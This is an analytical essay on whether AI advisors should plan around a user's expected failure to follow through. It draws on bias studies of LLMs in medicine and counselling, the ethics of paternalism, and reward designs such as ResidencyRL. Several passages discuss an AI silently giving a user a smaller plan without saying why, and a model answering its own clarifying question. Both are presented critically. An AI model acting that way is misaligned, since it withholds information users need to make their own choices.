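*The effect of patient race and socio-economic status on physicians' perceptions of patients* (van Ryn and Burke, 2000) surveyed 193 doctors about 618 visits by heart patients in New York State. The doctors rated Black patients as less likely than white patients to follow medical advice, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, income and how sick the patients were. They also viewed poorer patients' abilities and behavior more negatively. The survey didn't track which patients followed the advice, so it doesn't show how wrong the doctors were about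 each patient.

Such expectations can end up in medical records. For *Negative Patient Descriptors* (2022), Sun and colleagues searched 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical center for words such as "noncompliant," "refused" and "aggressive." Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having at least one negative description in their notes, after the researchers adjusted for health and other characteristics. Some of these patients may really have refused a treatment, but the next doctor to read "refused" may not learn why, for example that the patient could not afford it.

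*Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models* (2025) shows how hard it is to separate what patients do from what doctors record. The researchers used a language model to search the notes of 3,623 patients with high blood pressure and found nonadherence recorded for 21.7%, more often for Black patients. The recorded reasons included side effects, forgetting and trouble getting refills. Black patients may have missed more doses because they faced more of these obstacles, or doctors may have asked them more often or been more likely to record a lapse. A model trained only on the notes cannot distinguish between these explanations.

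### Whether language models presume the same things

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models link race with nonadherence. The researchers gave ten models words such as "reliable" and "non-compliant" and had them assign each word to either Black or white patients. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (a perfect match with the stereotype), GPT-4o scored 0.997. In another test, the model wrote profiles of a white patient and a Black patient, then had to say which was more likely to be adherent. In one example, GPT-4o chose the white patient and explained that the Black patient had "expressed distrust," though the researchers had given it no information about either patient's behavior.

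These tests are severe because the model has to choose one of the two groups, when a sensible person would say there is no basis for choosing. The link to decisions is also less clear than Jia and colleagues suggest in their summary. They say stronger associations predicted biased decisions, but their odds ratios are below 1, which means biased decisions were less common where the associations were stronger. They suggest that obvious bias triggers a model's safety training. A short instruction to be fair cut another model's score on patient race from 0.945 to 0.048. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

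Studies of medical advice that change only the patient's demographic details have mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models pain cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, either stated or suggested by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies showed a reliable difference. Average pain ratings stayed within one point on a ten-point scale, but the results for opioids were less precise, and differences of about 20 percentage points could not be ruled out in the smaller study. The choice of model and its settings mattered far more, with the same white male patients getting the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of replies.

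Young and Matthews also point out that a model may change its answer when someone asks the same question twice. Auditors who don't measure this can mistake random variation for bias.

Signs of poverty seem to affect models more consistently than race does. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) had ten models assess 100 invented patients with digestive problems. The odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment were 49% higher when a patient was labeled low-income than in the same case without the label.

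In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added a single detail, such as homelessness or a history of leaving the hospital against medical advice, to children's emergency cases. They told the models to ignore such details. One general model, Qwen2.5-7B, still changed its urgency rating in 16% of comparisons, while a version trained further on triage did so in 5%. The original cases had no added sentence, so some of the changes may reflect the extra text rather than what it said about the child.

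Chatbot users rarely state their race or income, but models can pick up clues. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models varied their medical, legal and salary advice based on signs of identity in how people wrote.

The way a medical note describes a patient can matter more than the patient's demographics. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, gave nine models notes with the same medical facts in neutral or stigmatizing language. In one neutral note, a patient with liver disease could not take his diuretics consistently because he had difficulty getting to the pharmacy. The stigmatizing version called him "intermittently noncompliant" and put "trouble" in quotation marks. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted the models toward less treatment, and more sentences shifted them further. For the patient with liver disease, the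 least-treatment option was just to reinforce the importance of adherence, much like the lecture in the blood-pressure case.

The models also rated their attitude to each patient on a ten-item scale, which included how likely the patient was to "fail to comply with medical advice." Stigmatizing language lowered every model's total score, but Huang and colleagues do not report results for this item separately. Asking the models to reason at greater length reduced the effect on treatment without removing it. Having them first rewrite the notes in neutral language worked less well.

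Models make similar assumptions outside medicine. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as school counselors. In planning for life after graduation, the models rated students labeled only as low-income 0.59 points below an unlabeled student on a four-point scale, and those labeled only as affluent 0.39 points above. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) found that models advising on job negotiations suggested lower salary targets to women and gave more weight to caregiving and flexibility.

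Concrete facts about the student reduced the bias in Adamczyk and colleagues' experiment. The average difference from the unlabeled student was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with details such as grades and attendance. So an advisor that asks the student with the warehouse job which hours are free should have less need to guess from their background. But models sometimes give too little weight to what a person tells them. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested agents that had access to private information about users' wealth. Even when users asked for the cheapest flight, the flights Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended to wealthy users cost $208 more than those it recommended to low-income users. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

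None of these studies measured whether models presume noncompliance when giving ordinary advice. Jia and colleagues forced a choice between two groups, and Huang and colleagues included expected noncompliance in a broader score. Nobody asked models to estimate how well users who differed only in race or income would follow through, allowed "I can't tell" as an answer, and then checked whether the models offered those users different plans.

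### When a group average misleads

Some groups have lower average adherence than others. Apart from the moral objection to judging individuals by statistics, an advisor can usually learn little about one person from such an average. Suppose 40% of one group and 30% of another are nonadherent, and a question about missed doses works as well in both groups as it did for Haynes and colleagues' patients.

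| Group's rate of nonadherence | After an admission | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 74% | 26% |
| 30% | 64% | 18% |

The groups differ by 10 points before anyone asks about missed doses, while the answer makes a difference of more than 45 points within either group. Someone from the "better" group who admits to missing doses is much more likely to be nonadherent than someone from the "worse" group who denies it. An advisor that relied on the group instead of asking would miss most of the available information.

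Averages also depend on the conditions in which people were treated. Cure rates with interferon poorly predicted how the same people would do on a short course of tablets, and adherence among Africans who had to pay for HIV drugs poorly predicted their adherence when the drugs were free. An advisor that withholds a plan because it expects failure never finds out whether the person would have succeeded, so its expectation goes uncorrected.

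A group rate is most useful when the group is defined by something close to the behavior itself. For example, nonadherence is common among patients whose blood pressure seems to resist treatment, which is a good reason to ask about missed tablets before adding a drug. The saver's three failed budgets are even better evidence because they show the saver's own behavior. But they may have failed because of a rent increase or a job loss that is now over.

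## Whether an advisor may plan around a person's expected failure

Suppose the saver's three budgets failed only because the saver lost interest within two months each time, and this will probably happen again. An advisor that predicts a fourth failure has good evidence about this particular person, but it still has to decide what it may do with the prediction. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about the closely related problem of whether people who expect to fail at the best course of action ought to attempt it anyway.

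### Professor Procrastinate

The best-known case comes from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Procrastinate is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, though nothing except himself would stop him. If he declines, the editor will find someone else who will write a decent review.

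According to *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, PhilPapers' summary of the debate, doing the thing well in such cases would be best, not doing it second best, and doing it badly worst, but the person would do it badly if they took it on. The car loan example has the same ranking, but the advisor knows only how likely the person is to stop halfway.

Actualists such as Jackson and Pargetter judge each option by what would happen if the person took it. They conclude that the professor should decline, because accepting would leave the book without a review. Possibilists conclude that he should accept and write the review, because he can do both and that would be best.

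The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations through their own faults. The professor is excused from accepting the invitation because he is lazy, though a hardworking colleague would have to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a similar case, in which someone invited to an ex-partner's wedding could go and be pleasant, but would actually get drunk and ruin it. Staying home seems wise, but it seems odd that a person can avoid a duty to behave well at the wedding just because they would behave badly.

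Possibilism has the opposite problem, because acting on it can predictably lead to the worst result. The professor accepts, as possibilism requires, and then doesn't write the review, as everyone expected. This harms the book's author at least as much as it harms him.

Critics also object that actualists ask for the impossible. Actualists say the professor ought to decline, but also that he ought to accept and then write, and he cannot do both. Jackson and Pargetter reply, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he ought to decline only because he would not write. If he did accept and write, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have done everything he ought. Another passage, in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), explains that the answer depends on which options are compared. He should say no if the choice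 is between yes and no, but say yes and write if it is between whole courses of action.

An advisor can give both answers in one reply. It could tell the professor to accept if he will start this week, and otherwise to decline today so that the editor can ask someone else.

Cohen's *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* compares these views with a third, securitism. Securitists count an act as an option only if the person can ensure it by what they decide now. If the professor would write the review after blocking out Friday and promising the editor a date, he should accept, and "I probably won't" is no excuse. If any resolution he makes today would be gone by Friday, he cannot now ensure that he will write it, and he should decline. Securitism seems closer to how people judge each other, although it still excuses someone whose resolutions never last.

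Securitism also helps explain why automatic transfers are good advice. Saving $500 by hand every month for a year depends on twelve later decisions that the saver cannot make today, but setting up an automatic transfer takes only one, which the saver can make while still motivated.

All three views assume there is already a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* develops an alternative for people who think that free choice requires an open future. On this view, he is only more or less likely to write, and his obligations have to depend on the chances. An AI advisor is in much the same position whether or not people have free will, because it only ever has a probability that the user will follow through.

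### Advising someone else

When the professor declines because he "won't get around to it," he treats his own conduct as something outside his control, although he is the one person who controls it. A friend, who doesn't control it, can sensibly tell him to decline without thinking that he was entitled to be lazy, so even a possibilist about the professor's duties can give actualist advice. The actualist answer is therefore easier to defend when the question is what an advisor should recommend.

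Other differences call for more caution from an advisor, which usually knows less than the professor does about why he failed before. Its advice can also change the outcome, since someone told that they will fail may stop trying or may try to prove the advisor wrong. And the professor has to bear the consequences of the choice. The partial-adherence model can identify the recommendation with the best expected result, but not whether the person is entitled to know how the advisor arrived at it.

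### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn them. Soft paternalists would allow a bystander to stop the person to find out whether they know about the danger. If they know and still want to cross, the bystander must let them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism defines soft paternalism as the view that the state may interfere only when it needs to determine whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. Hard paternalists think interference is sometimes justified even when the choice is informed and voluntary.

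In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill against interference. One is that interfering usually does more harm than good, partly because people tend to know their own interests best. The other is that free choice is valuable in itself. Dworkin thinks the first argument can establish only a presumption against interfering. That argument would weaken if AI models got better at predicting what people will do. The second would not, because the decision still belongs to the saver even if the advisor correctly predicts that the saver will quit.

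Thaddeus Pope, a legal scholar who defends hard paternalism under seven conditions, answers another objection, that people develop by making choices. The objection matters for an advisor that people consult for years. A student who only gets timetables designed for someone who gives up easily has little chance to learn how much they can manage.

It also matters whose standards the advisor applies. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes between judging a person mistaken by their own standards and by someone else's. The saver wants to save $6,000 and not give up again, so an advisor that doubts the $500 plan can appeal to those aims. But Ben-Moshe includes a person's "true" or "ideal" self among the internal standards, and an advisor could easily invent an ideal saver who agrees with it.

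### Three ways to use the prediction

The advisor could recommend the automatic transfer of $300 and never mention the $500 plan. A soft paternalist cannot defend this, because leaving out the larger plan makes the saver's choice less informed. Even if the saver's later loss of motivation won't be fully voluntary, the advisor is restricting today's choice between the two plans, and nothing suggests that the saver is unfit to make it.

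Hard paternalism would have to prevent a serious harm to be justified, and a missed savings target hardly counts as one. Pope notes that the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress defend hard paternalism only in individual acts, not as a policy. A model that secretly gave the easier plan to every user with a poor record would be following a policy, even if each decision looked like an individual judgment.

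Every advisor leaves out some options, and most omissions are harmless. Seana Shiffrin argued in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that an act is paternalistic largely because of its motive, which is to substitute one's own judgment for another person's on a matter that is theirs to decide. By that test, an advisor may leave out a savings product because its fees are too high for anyone. Leaving out the $500 plan because this saver would fail at it may be paternalistic, and the advisor should be willing to tell the saver why it was left out.

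An advisor that expects a saver to fall short could say so by offering both plans: "$500 a month gets you to $6,000. Your last three budgets stopped by the second month, so I'd lean toward $300 by automatic transfer, which gets you $3,600. Which would you rather try?" The saver remains free to choose either plan. The presentation can still influence them, since people tend to accept whichever option is listed first or recommended, but they can see that influence and disagree with the reason for it.

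Of the three options, asking first is most like stopping someone at the bridge. The advisor asks what went wrong with the earlier budgets, and the answer may show that the prediction was mistaken. But having to explain past failures before getting any help may feel more patronizing than being given two plans. The advisor should also be prepared to act on the answer. Asking serves no purpose if the advisor learns that a rent increase caused all three failures and still offers only the smaller plan.

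### Whether prediction is disrespectful

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes to other people. Normally we treat them as participants, which means we listen to their reasons and hold them to what they say. We can also take an objective attitude and see a person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained." An advisor that picks a plan by estimating the user's chance of failure seems to take the objective attitude. Berislav Marušić makes a related point in *Evidence and Agency* (2015) about people who promise something difficult, such as giving up smoking. Whether they keep the promise is up to them, so a friend who answers only with relapse statistics is refusing to take their word.

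The reply is that ignoring a known weakness is negligent. Suppose an advisor knows that someone has abandoned every repayment plan, and still helps them spend their whole emergency fund on the car loan. If the boiler then breaks and they can't pay for the repair, having taken them at their word is a poor defense. People also often plan around their own weaknesses, by setting two alarms or by locking up their savings, as some of the Philippine bank's customers did. Someone who asks for help because they keep failing wants the advisor to take the failures into account.

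An advisor who predicts that a saver will fail is making the same prediction the saver could make about themselves, so the disrespect must lie in how the advisor uses it. The charge of disrespect is strongest when the advisor silently replaces the plan, because the saver cannot dispute a prediction they never hear. It is much weaker if the advisor states the prediction, gives the evidence, and accepts the saver's decision to try anyway.

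### Beliefs based on group statistics

The saver's own record supports the prediction, but sometimes an advisor has only an average for people of the same age or income. Many expectations about groups have turned out to be false, including those about African HIV patients. Philosophers also disagree about what is wrong with relying on a true statistic.

In *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), Tamar Gendler discusses a dinner that the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted at a private club in Washington in 1995. A white woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men in the club at the time probably did work there, so the odds may have favored her guess.

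Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue in *Doxastic Wronging* (2019) that a belief can wrong someone even if the believer never acts on it. They also defend a form of moral encroachment, the view that a belief needs stronger evidence when holding it could wrong somebody. A statistic that would justify a guess about the weather may then be too weak to justify a belief about Franklin.

Georgi Gardiner rejects this in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018). Gardiner argues that evidence alone determines whether a belief is justified, and that objectionable beliefs about groups usually fail that standard already because the believer has overlooked evidence or other possibilities. Gendler adds that ignoring accurate base rates has a downside too. For example, a doctor who disregards a real difference in risk may miss a disease.

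An AI advisor may not have beliefs in the sense these philosophers mean, and it can assign a 40% chance of failure instead of believing outright that someone will fail. The problem remains, because a user who gets a lesser plan loses the same opportunity either way. Sarah Moss's *Moral Encroachment* (2018) proposes a rule that also applies to probabilities, which is to keep in mind that the person may be an exception. For an advisor, that usually means asking the user. The woman at the club could have asked Franklin whether he worked there, which would have been awkward but much less insulting than the order.

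### Long-acting contraception

Contraception is one of the clearest examples of a plan that works well when followed exactly but less well in practice. *Contraceptive Technology*, an American reference book, estimates how many women in 100 become pregnant in their first year of using each method, under both perfect and typical use. Perfect use means following the instructions every time. Typical use means average use, including missed pills and sex without a condom.

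| Method | Perfect use | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Condom | 2 | 13 |
| Pill | 0.3 | 7 |
| Injection every three months | 0.2 | 4 |
| Copper IUD | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Implant | 0.1 | 0.1 |

According to the 2018 edition, the contraceptive pill is slightly more reliable with perfect use than a copper intrauterine device (IUD), which a clinician places in the womb. With typical use, the pill fails almost nine times as often as the copper IUD. An advisor that expects a user to miss pills therefore has a strong reason to recommend an IUD or an implant, since both work for years without the user doing anything.

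The Contraceptive CHOICE Project gave 9,256 women and girls in the St. Louis area the reversible method of their choice free for two to three years. About 75% chose an IUD or implant. In *Effectiveness of Long-Acting Reversible Contraception* (2012), Brooke Winner, Jeffrey Peipert and colleagues followed 7,486 of the participants. Users of the pill, patch or ring had 4.55 pregnancies from contraceptive failure per 100 women a year, while users of IUDs and implants had 0.27. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk was about 22 times as high with the pill, patch or ring.

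Participants chose their own methods, so women who picked the pill may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. But most of the gap is probably real, because the mechanism is plain. A randomized trial by Cynthia Harper and colleagues (2015) supports this. Staff at 20 of 40 American clinics received training in counseling about IUDs and implants and in placing them. At those clinics, 28% of women chose an IUD or implant, compared with 17% at the others. The pregnancy rate at the trained clinics was about half as high among women who had come for family planning, but no lower among women who had come for an abortion.

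In the Contraceptive CHOICE Project, pill, patch and ring users under 21 had nearly twice the risk of unintended pregnancy that older users had. Even at that higher rate, more than nine in ten of the younger users would go a year without a pregnancy. An advisor that steered teenagers toward implants because of the age difference might therefore be planning around a failure that most of them would not have that year.

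In *Women or LARC First?* (2014), Anu Manchikanti Gomez and colleagues objected to such steering, warning that promoting long-acting reversible contraception (LARC) to groups with high rates of unintended pregnancy could limit the choices of young women, poor women and women of color. There were precedents in the early 1990s, when some American judges ordered women to use Norplant, an early implant, as a condition of probation, and lawmakers proposed paying women on welfare to use it.

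More recent evidence suggests that clinicians still treat patients differently. Christine Dehlendorf and colleagues (2010) showed 524 health care providers videos of actors playing patients. Among low-income patients, the odds that a provider would recommend an IUD were about three times as high for Black and Latina women as for white women. Jenny Higgins and colleagues (2016) held interviews and focus groups with 50 young women in Wisconsin and heard about clinicians who were reluctant to remove a device when asked.

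Contraception differs most from saving in how hard it can be to stop. A saver can cancel an automatic transfer in a minute, but a woman who wants to stop using an implant needs an appointment and a clinician willing to remove it. The implant stays in place without any action from her, which protects her from the risk of forgetting a pill but also makes it harder to act on a change of mind.

Supporters of long-acting methods reply that poor women have often been unable to afford them, and that failing to mention the most reliable option also limits a woman's choices. In CHOICE, 86% of women with an IUD or implant were still using it after a year, compared with 55% of those on the pill. That doesn't suggest that most women with an IUD or implant had accepted something they disliked. But the project's counselors presented the most effective methods first, as though effectiveness mattered most.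 Some women care more about avoiding hormones or heavy periods, or about being able to stop on their own.

The objection therefore holds against steering, but not against telling people the typical-use figures. If a 19-year-old asks an AI advisor about the pill, the advisor can ask what matters to her and whether she has taken a daily tablet before. It can give the perfect-use and typical-use figures for both the pill and the implant, and explain how she would stop using each. It should do the same for a 35-year-old lawyer. If the younger woman chooses the pill, the advisor can help her pick a time of day to take it and tell her what to do if she misses one.

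### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, contains Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, and the company also uses it in training. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec and released the current version on October 29, 2026, announcing it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The table draws on summaries and quotations of the new Spec in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

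| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Claude may voice concerns but should respect users' decisions about their own lives | GPT should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Wellbeing | Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic | GPT should attend to people's circumstances and can raise consequences they have overlooked |
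| Assumptions about users | Claude should not assume more than is reasonable about what users "really" want | GPT should use memories and past chats without overgeneralizing from them |
| Clarifying questions | Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not check in needlessly on simple tasks it carries out itself | GPT should ask when necessary, and check when users might not endorse their own request on reflection |

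The two companies agree on a good deal. Askell and Carlsmith object to models that help with a "watered-down version of the task" without telling the user why, or that are condescending about people's ability to make informed decisions. OpenAI lets GPT point out that a user might later regret something, such as sending an angry email, but GPT must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made." Both positions count against silently replacing the saver's plan.

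But they don't settle the matter. An advisor that believes $300 is the best plan for this saver might not regard it as watered down. OpenAI's rule is about predicting what users will decide, whereas the advisor here is predicting that the saver will decide on one thing and do another. Mowshowitz also reports that GPT should work what it knows from context into its replies silently or naturally where possible. That is convenient when the context is a user's favorite programming language, but when it is three failed budgets, the user could get a smaller savings plan with no explanation.

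These principles also don't specify how much evidence a model needs before raising the possibility that the user will fail, or whether an average for the user's age group counts as evidence. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

The question is harder when a business builds on these models. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect a business's reasonable product decisions without asking for reasons, and OpenAI lets developers direct their applications within limits. The business behind a budgeting app might instruct the model to offer only small, easy plans because its customers tend to quit. That could be an ordinary product decision, or it could be the silent replacement that both companies seem to oppose. It would help if the business told customers that its app specializes in easy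 plans, since the saver could then go elsewhere for the $500 plan.

Published rules describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models may not fully follow them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude may fall short of the constitution.

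## Training models to ask and to allow for what users do

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to ask when a request is unclear, but a common training method rewards models for answering immediately. Researchers have since found ways to reward useful questions. It is harder to reward models for making plans that users will carry out.

### Why raters prefer an immediate answer

Developers often train models on people's preferences. Raters read a conversation and rank several possible next replies, and the training makes the model more likely to write replies like the top-ranked ones. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that models rarely ask questions because raters have to judge a question without seeing what it leads to.

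In the blood-pressure case, a rater might compare a thorough explanation of options for a third drug with a reply that asks how often the user took the first two. The rater does not know that the user skips tablets, so they will probably prefer the explanation, which looks complete, to a question that has not helped the user yet.

Zhang, Knox and Choi used simulated users to answer each clarifying question, and ranked the question by how many of those users then got the answer they wanted. For example, someone who asks about "football" may mean either of two sports, and a good question lets the model help both kinds of user. If a question and a direct answer did equally well, they ranked the direct answer higher.

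On short factual questions, models trained this way scored about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale than models trained on ratings of single replies. Deciding when to ask was harder. One model's decisions matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. This may be partly because the model had learned not to ask when it couldn't use the answer.

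### Scoring the rest of the conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to longer tasks such as writing and programming. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's score combines how well the task turned out with an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also deletes common words, which the user didn't ask for, and another first asks about the user's preferences. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply rated the code as more helpful, but the question scored higher when the scores were based on simulated continuations of the conversation. In a study in which 201 people wrote documents with an AI model, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut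 the time people spent by 10.4%.

In *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions: A Case Study in Clinical Reasoning*, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained models to ask better medical questions. They defined a good question as clear, focused, answerable, medically accurate, relevant to the diagnosis and free of leading wording. They had a language model rewrite real questions from a Reddit health forum to be better or worse in one of these respects, then trained other models to prefer the better versions. In simulated consultations, the accuracy of the larger of their two models rose from 72.5% to 88.1%, a 56.6% reduction in errors. Most of that gain came from the original human questions, since training on them alone raised accuracy to 85.1%.

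These experiments used small models that newer ones have replaced, but larger models from 2026 still seldom ask. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed information from real requests to a commercial assistant. A request to summarize an article's economic implications in five bullet points became "Help me work on this article." GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in response to 3.6% to 10.8% of the vaguest requests.

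Zhang, Bao and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, by comparing several questions it could ask at the same point in a conversation. They scored each question on the missing facts it brought out immediately and on how good the final answer could then become. After training, the model asked a question in response to 91.2% of the vaguest requests, up from 2.0%. On a different set of ambiguous questions, the share rose only from 1.1% to 16.3%.

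A model also has to wait for the user's answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses one reward for the decision to ask and another for how useful the question is. Without the first reward, the model asked less often, and its questions failed about twice as often. In many of the failures, the model wrote a question and then supplied a plausible answer itself. An advisor that did this when asking about skipped tablets would be assuming the user's answer.

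*When and What to Ask* (2026) penalizes models for giving a final answer too early. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models still struggle to answer well once the user has clarified the question.

### How ResidencyRL trains a model

Google's ResidencyRL applies reinforcement learning to whole medical consultations. Liévin and colleagues started with Gemini 3.5 Flash and about 57,000 generated cases. To make each case, a program picks the patient's age, location, personality and complaint, then a language model writes a matching medical history. Another model call corrects or rejects cases that make no medical sense, and the program removes near-duplicates.

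About 5,000 of the cases train the model to take a history. Each includes a hidden fact, the question that reveals it, and the diagnoses a doctor would reach with and without it. One of these cases is about Wendi, whose lips swelled because of the blood-pressure drug lisinopril. A model that never asks for the name of her pill could easily accept her guess that she has an allergy. In the sample conversation, the model gets the name and classifies the case as an emergency.

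When the model asks several questions at once, the simulated patient answers only the first, so the model gains little from asking a long list. Another 2,583 cases are adversarial, with patients who may play down dangerous symptoms or try to manipulate the doctor. These cases have three levels of difficulty, ranging from patients who give in after one direct question to patients who keep up the deception for several turns and deflect even direct questions until the model has asked persistently and with empathy. Adversarial cases make up 2% of the training mix, history-taking cases make up 15%, and the rest are ordinary consultations.

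After each consultation, an AI judge scores the conversation and the documents the model has submitted. The reward is:

reward = primary score − penalties

primary score = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 intake + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style)

"Management" is the treatment plan and its urgency, and "intake" is how thoroughly the model asked about the patient's life, medicines, symptoms and exposures. The judge mostly gives marks from 1 to 5, which the program converts to a scale from 0 to 1. A consultation marked 4 on everything gets 0.75 in each category and a primary score of 2.25.

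Penalties can outweigh the 2.25 points. Inventing part of the patient's history subtracts 2 points. In adversarial cases, missing a danger sign subtracts 3, which would reduce the 2.25 to −0.75. The penalty for long conversations rises from 0.1 points at 30 turns to 1 point at 40.

Asking about medicines is one of four equal parts of intake, so going from the worst mark to the best directly adds only 0.08 points. Asking Wendi for the name of her pill raises the score mainly by leading to the right diagnosis, worth up to 0.67 points, and the right plan, worth up to 1. The scoring weights therefore strongly reward looking for facts that change the diagnosis or the written plan.

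The model attempts each case several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that case. During training, the median consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23.

### What the training achieved

Liévin and colleagues compared the trained model with the original on 200 new adversarial cases. The share with a good diagnosis rose from 81.0% to 88.0%, though the margins of error overlap. The share with a missed danger sign fell from 45.5% to 31.5%. The trained model still failed to ask a required question in 43.5% of cases, down from 65.5%.

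The judge used the same marking scheme as in training, so these results mainly show that the model learned what the scheme rewards. In 200 ordinary cases, the share of good diagnoses rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%. The average mark for asking about the patient's social life and habits doubled, from 1.3 to 2.6 out of 5, but was still the lowest. A doctor would learn about night shifts or a sick parent by asking these questions.

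Better evidence comes from a blind test in which clinicians compared the two models on 97 cases designed by other clinicians. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases and judged that it gathered information more completely in 90.7%. The patients were still simulated. On AgentClinic, a test from outside the project, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.2 points on one set of cases and 6.5 on another, but chance could explain both gains.

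Showing the model good examples worked less well than training it. When Liévin and colleagues put five of the best training conversations into the original model's instructions, it held longer consultations than the trained model, averaging 22.3 turns against 19.9, but scored lower on all four measures they compared.

### What happens after the consultation

The plan for Wendi is to stop lisinopril, go to an emergency department and switch to another kind of drug, such as amlodipine. Amlodipine is a calcium-channel blocker, the type that made the other user's ankles swell. If Wendi's ankles also swelled and she stopped taking it after two weeks, the reward would not change, because the judge would already have scored the plan and the simulator does not model what happens after a treatment is prescribed.

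The judge can partly account for this in advance, because top marks for management require a plan that suits the patient's circumstances. But if the judge overrates a plan that Wendi would abandon, nothing later in the training corrects the mistake. The case generator gives patients personality traits, including low conscientiousness, which it treats as a predictor of nonadherence. But every training case ends after one visit, so the training never shows whether a patient with this trait skips tablets.

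The model also gets little practice in agreeing on a plan with the patient. It submits the plan through software that the simulated patient cannot see, and loses 2 points if it reveals the version meant for clinicians during the conversation. Wendi is told only that a provider will be with her shortly. This design makes sense for a system that prepares cases for a clinician, but an AI advisor has to discuss the plan with the user and respond if they say they cannot face taking another tablet.

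The trained model's score for management reasoning did rise, from 80.1% to 88.4%, on a separate test with three visits per patient. Liévin and colleagues suggest that future training should cover several visits and let the model see how patients respond to treatment.

### A reward based on what the user does

Chen and colleagues, who tested advice on *Flappy Bird* players, define the value of a piece of advice by what the person does after receiving it. In simplified form:

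value of advice = the sum, over everything the person might do, of (the chance that they do it after this advice × the value of the result)

An AI advisor's training could use the same idea. Once the conversation ends, the simulated user would live through the following weeks and decide at each step whether to carry out the plan, given their money, working hours and side effects. The reward could then be:

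reward = value to the user of what happened − burden of the questions − penalties for breaking rules

Suppose half of the simulated savers would transfer $500 by hand every month for a year, and the other half would stop after two months. All of them would keep up an automatic transfer of $300 a month. A judge that assumes savers follow the plan compares $6,000 with $3,600 and rewards the manual plan. A reward based on what savers do slightly favors the automatic transfer, because half of the savers on the manual plan end up with only $1,000, which brings its average down to $3,500. If the model asks about past budgets, gets truthful answers and recommends the right plan to each group, the average rises to $4,800. The model would learn to ask because asking improves the results, without a separate reward for questions.

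These numbers are invented. To make simulated users behave realistically, developers would need records from real people of:

- the plan they agreed to, their aims, and the circumstances they did and did not mention;
- which steps they took each week and why they stopped, including people who dropped out;
- what happened as a result, checked for at least some of them against something other than their own reports, such as pill bottles or bank transfers they had agreed to share;
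- what similar people did when they had a different plan.

The last item is the hardest to get because people who choose small savings plans may differ from those who choose large ones. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign people to one of several reasonable plans.

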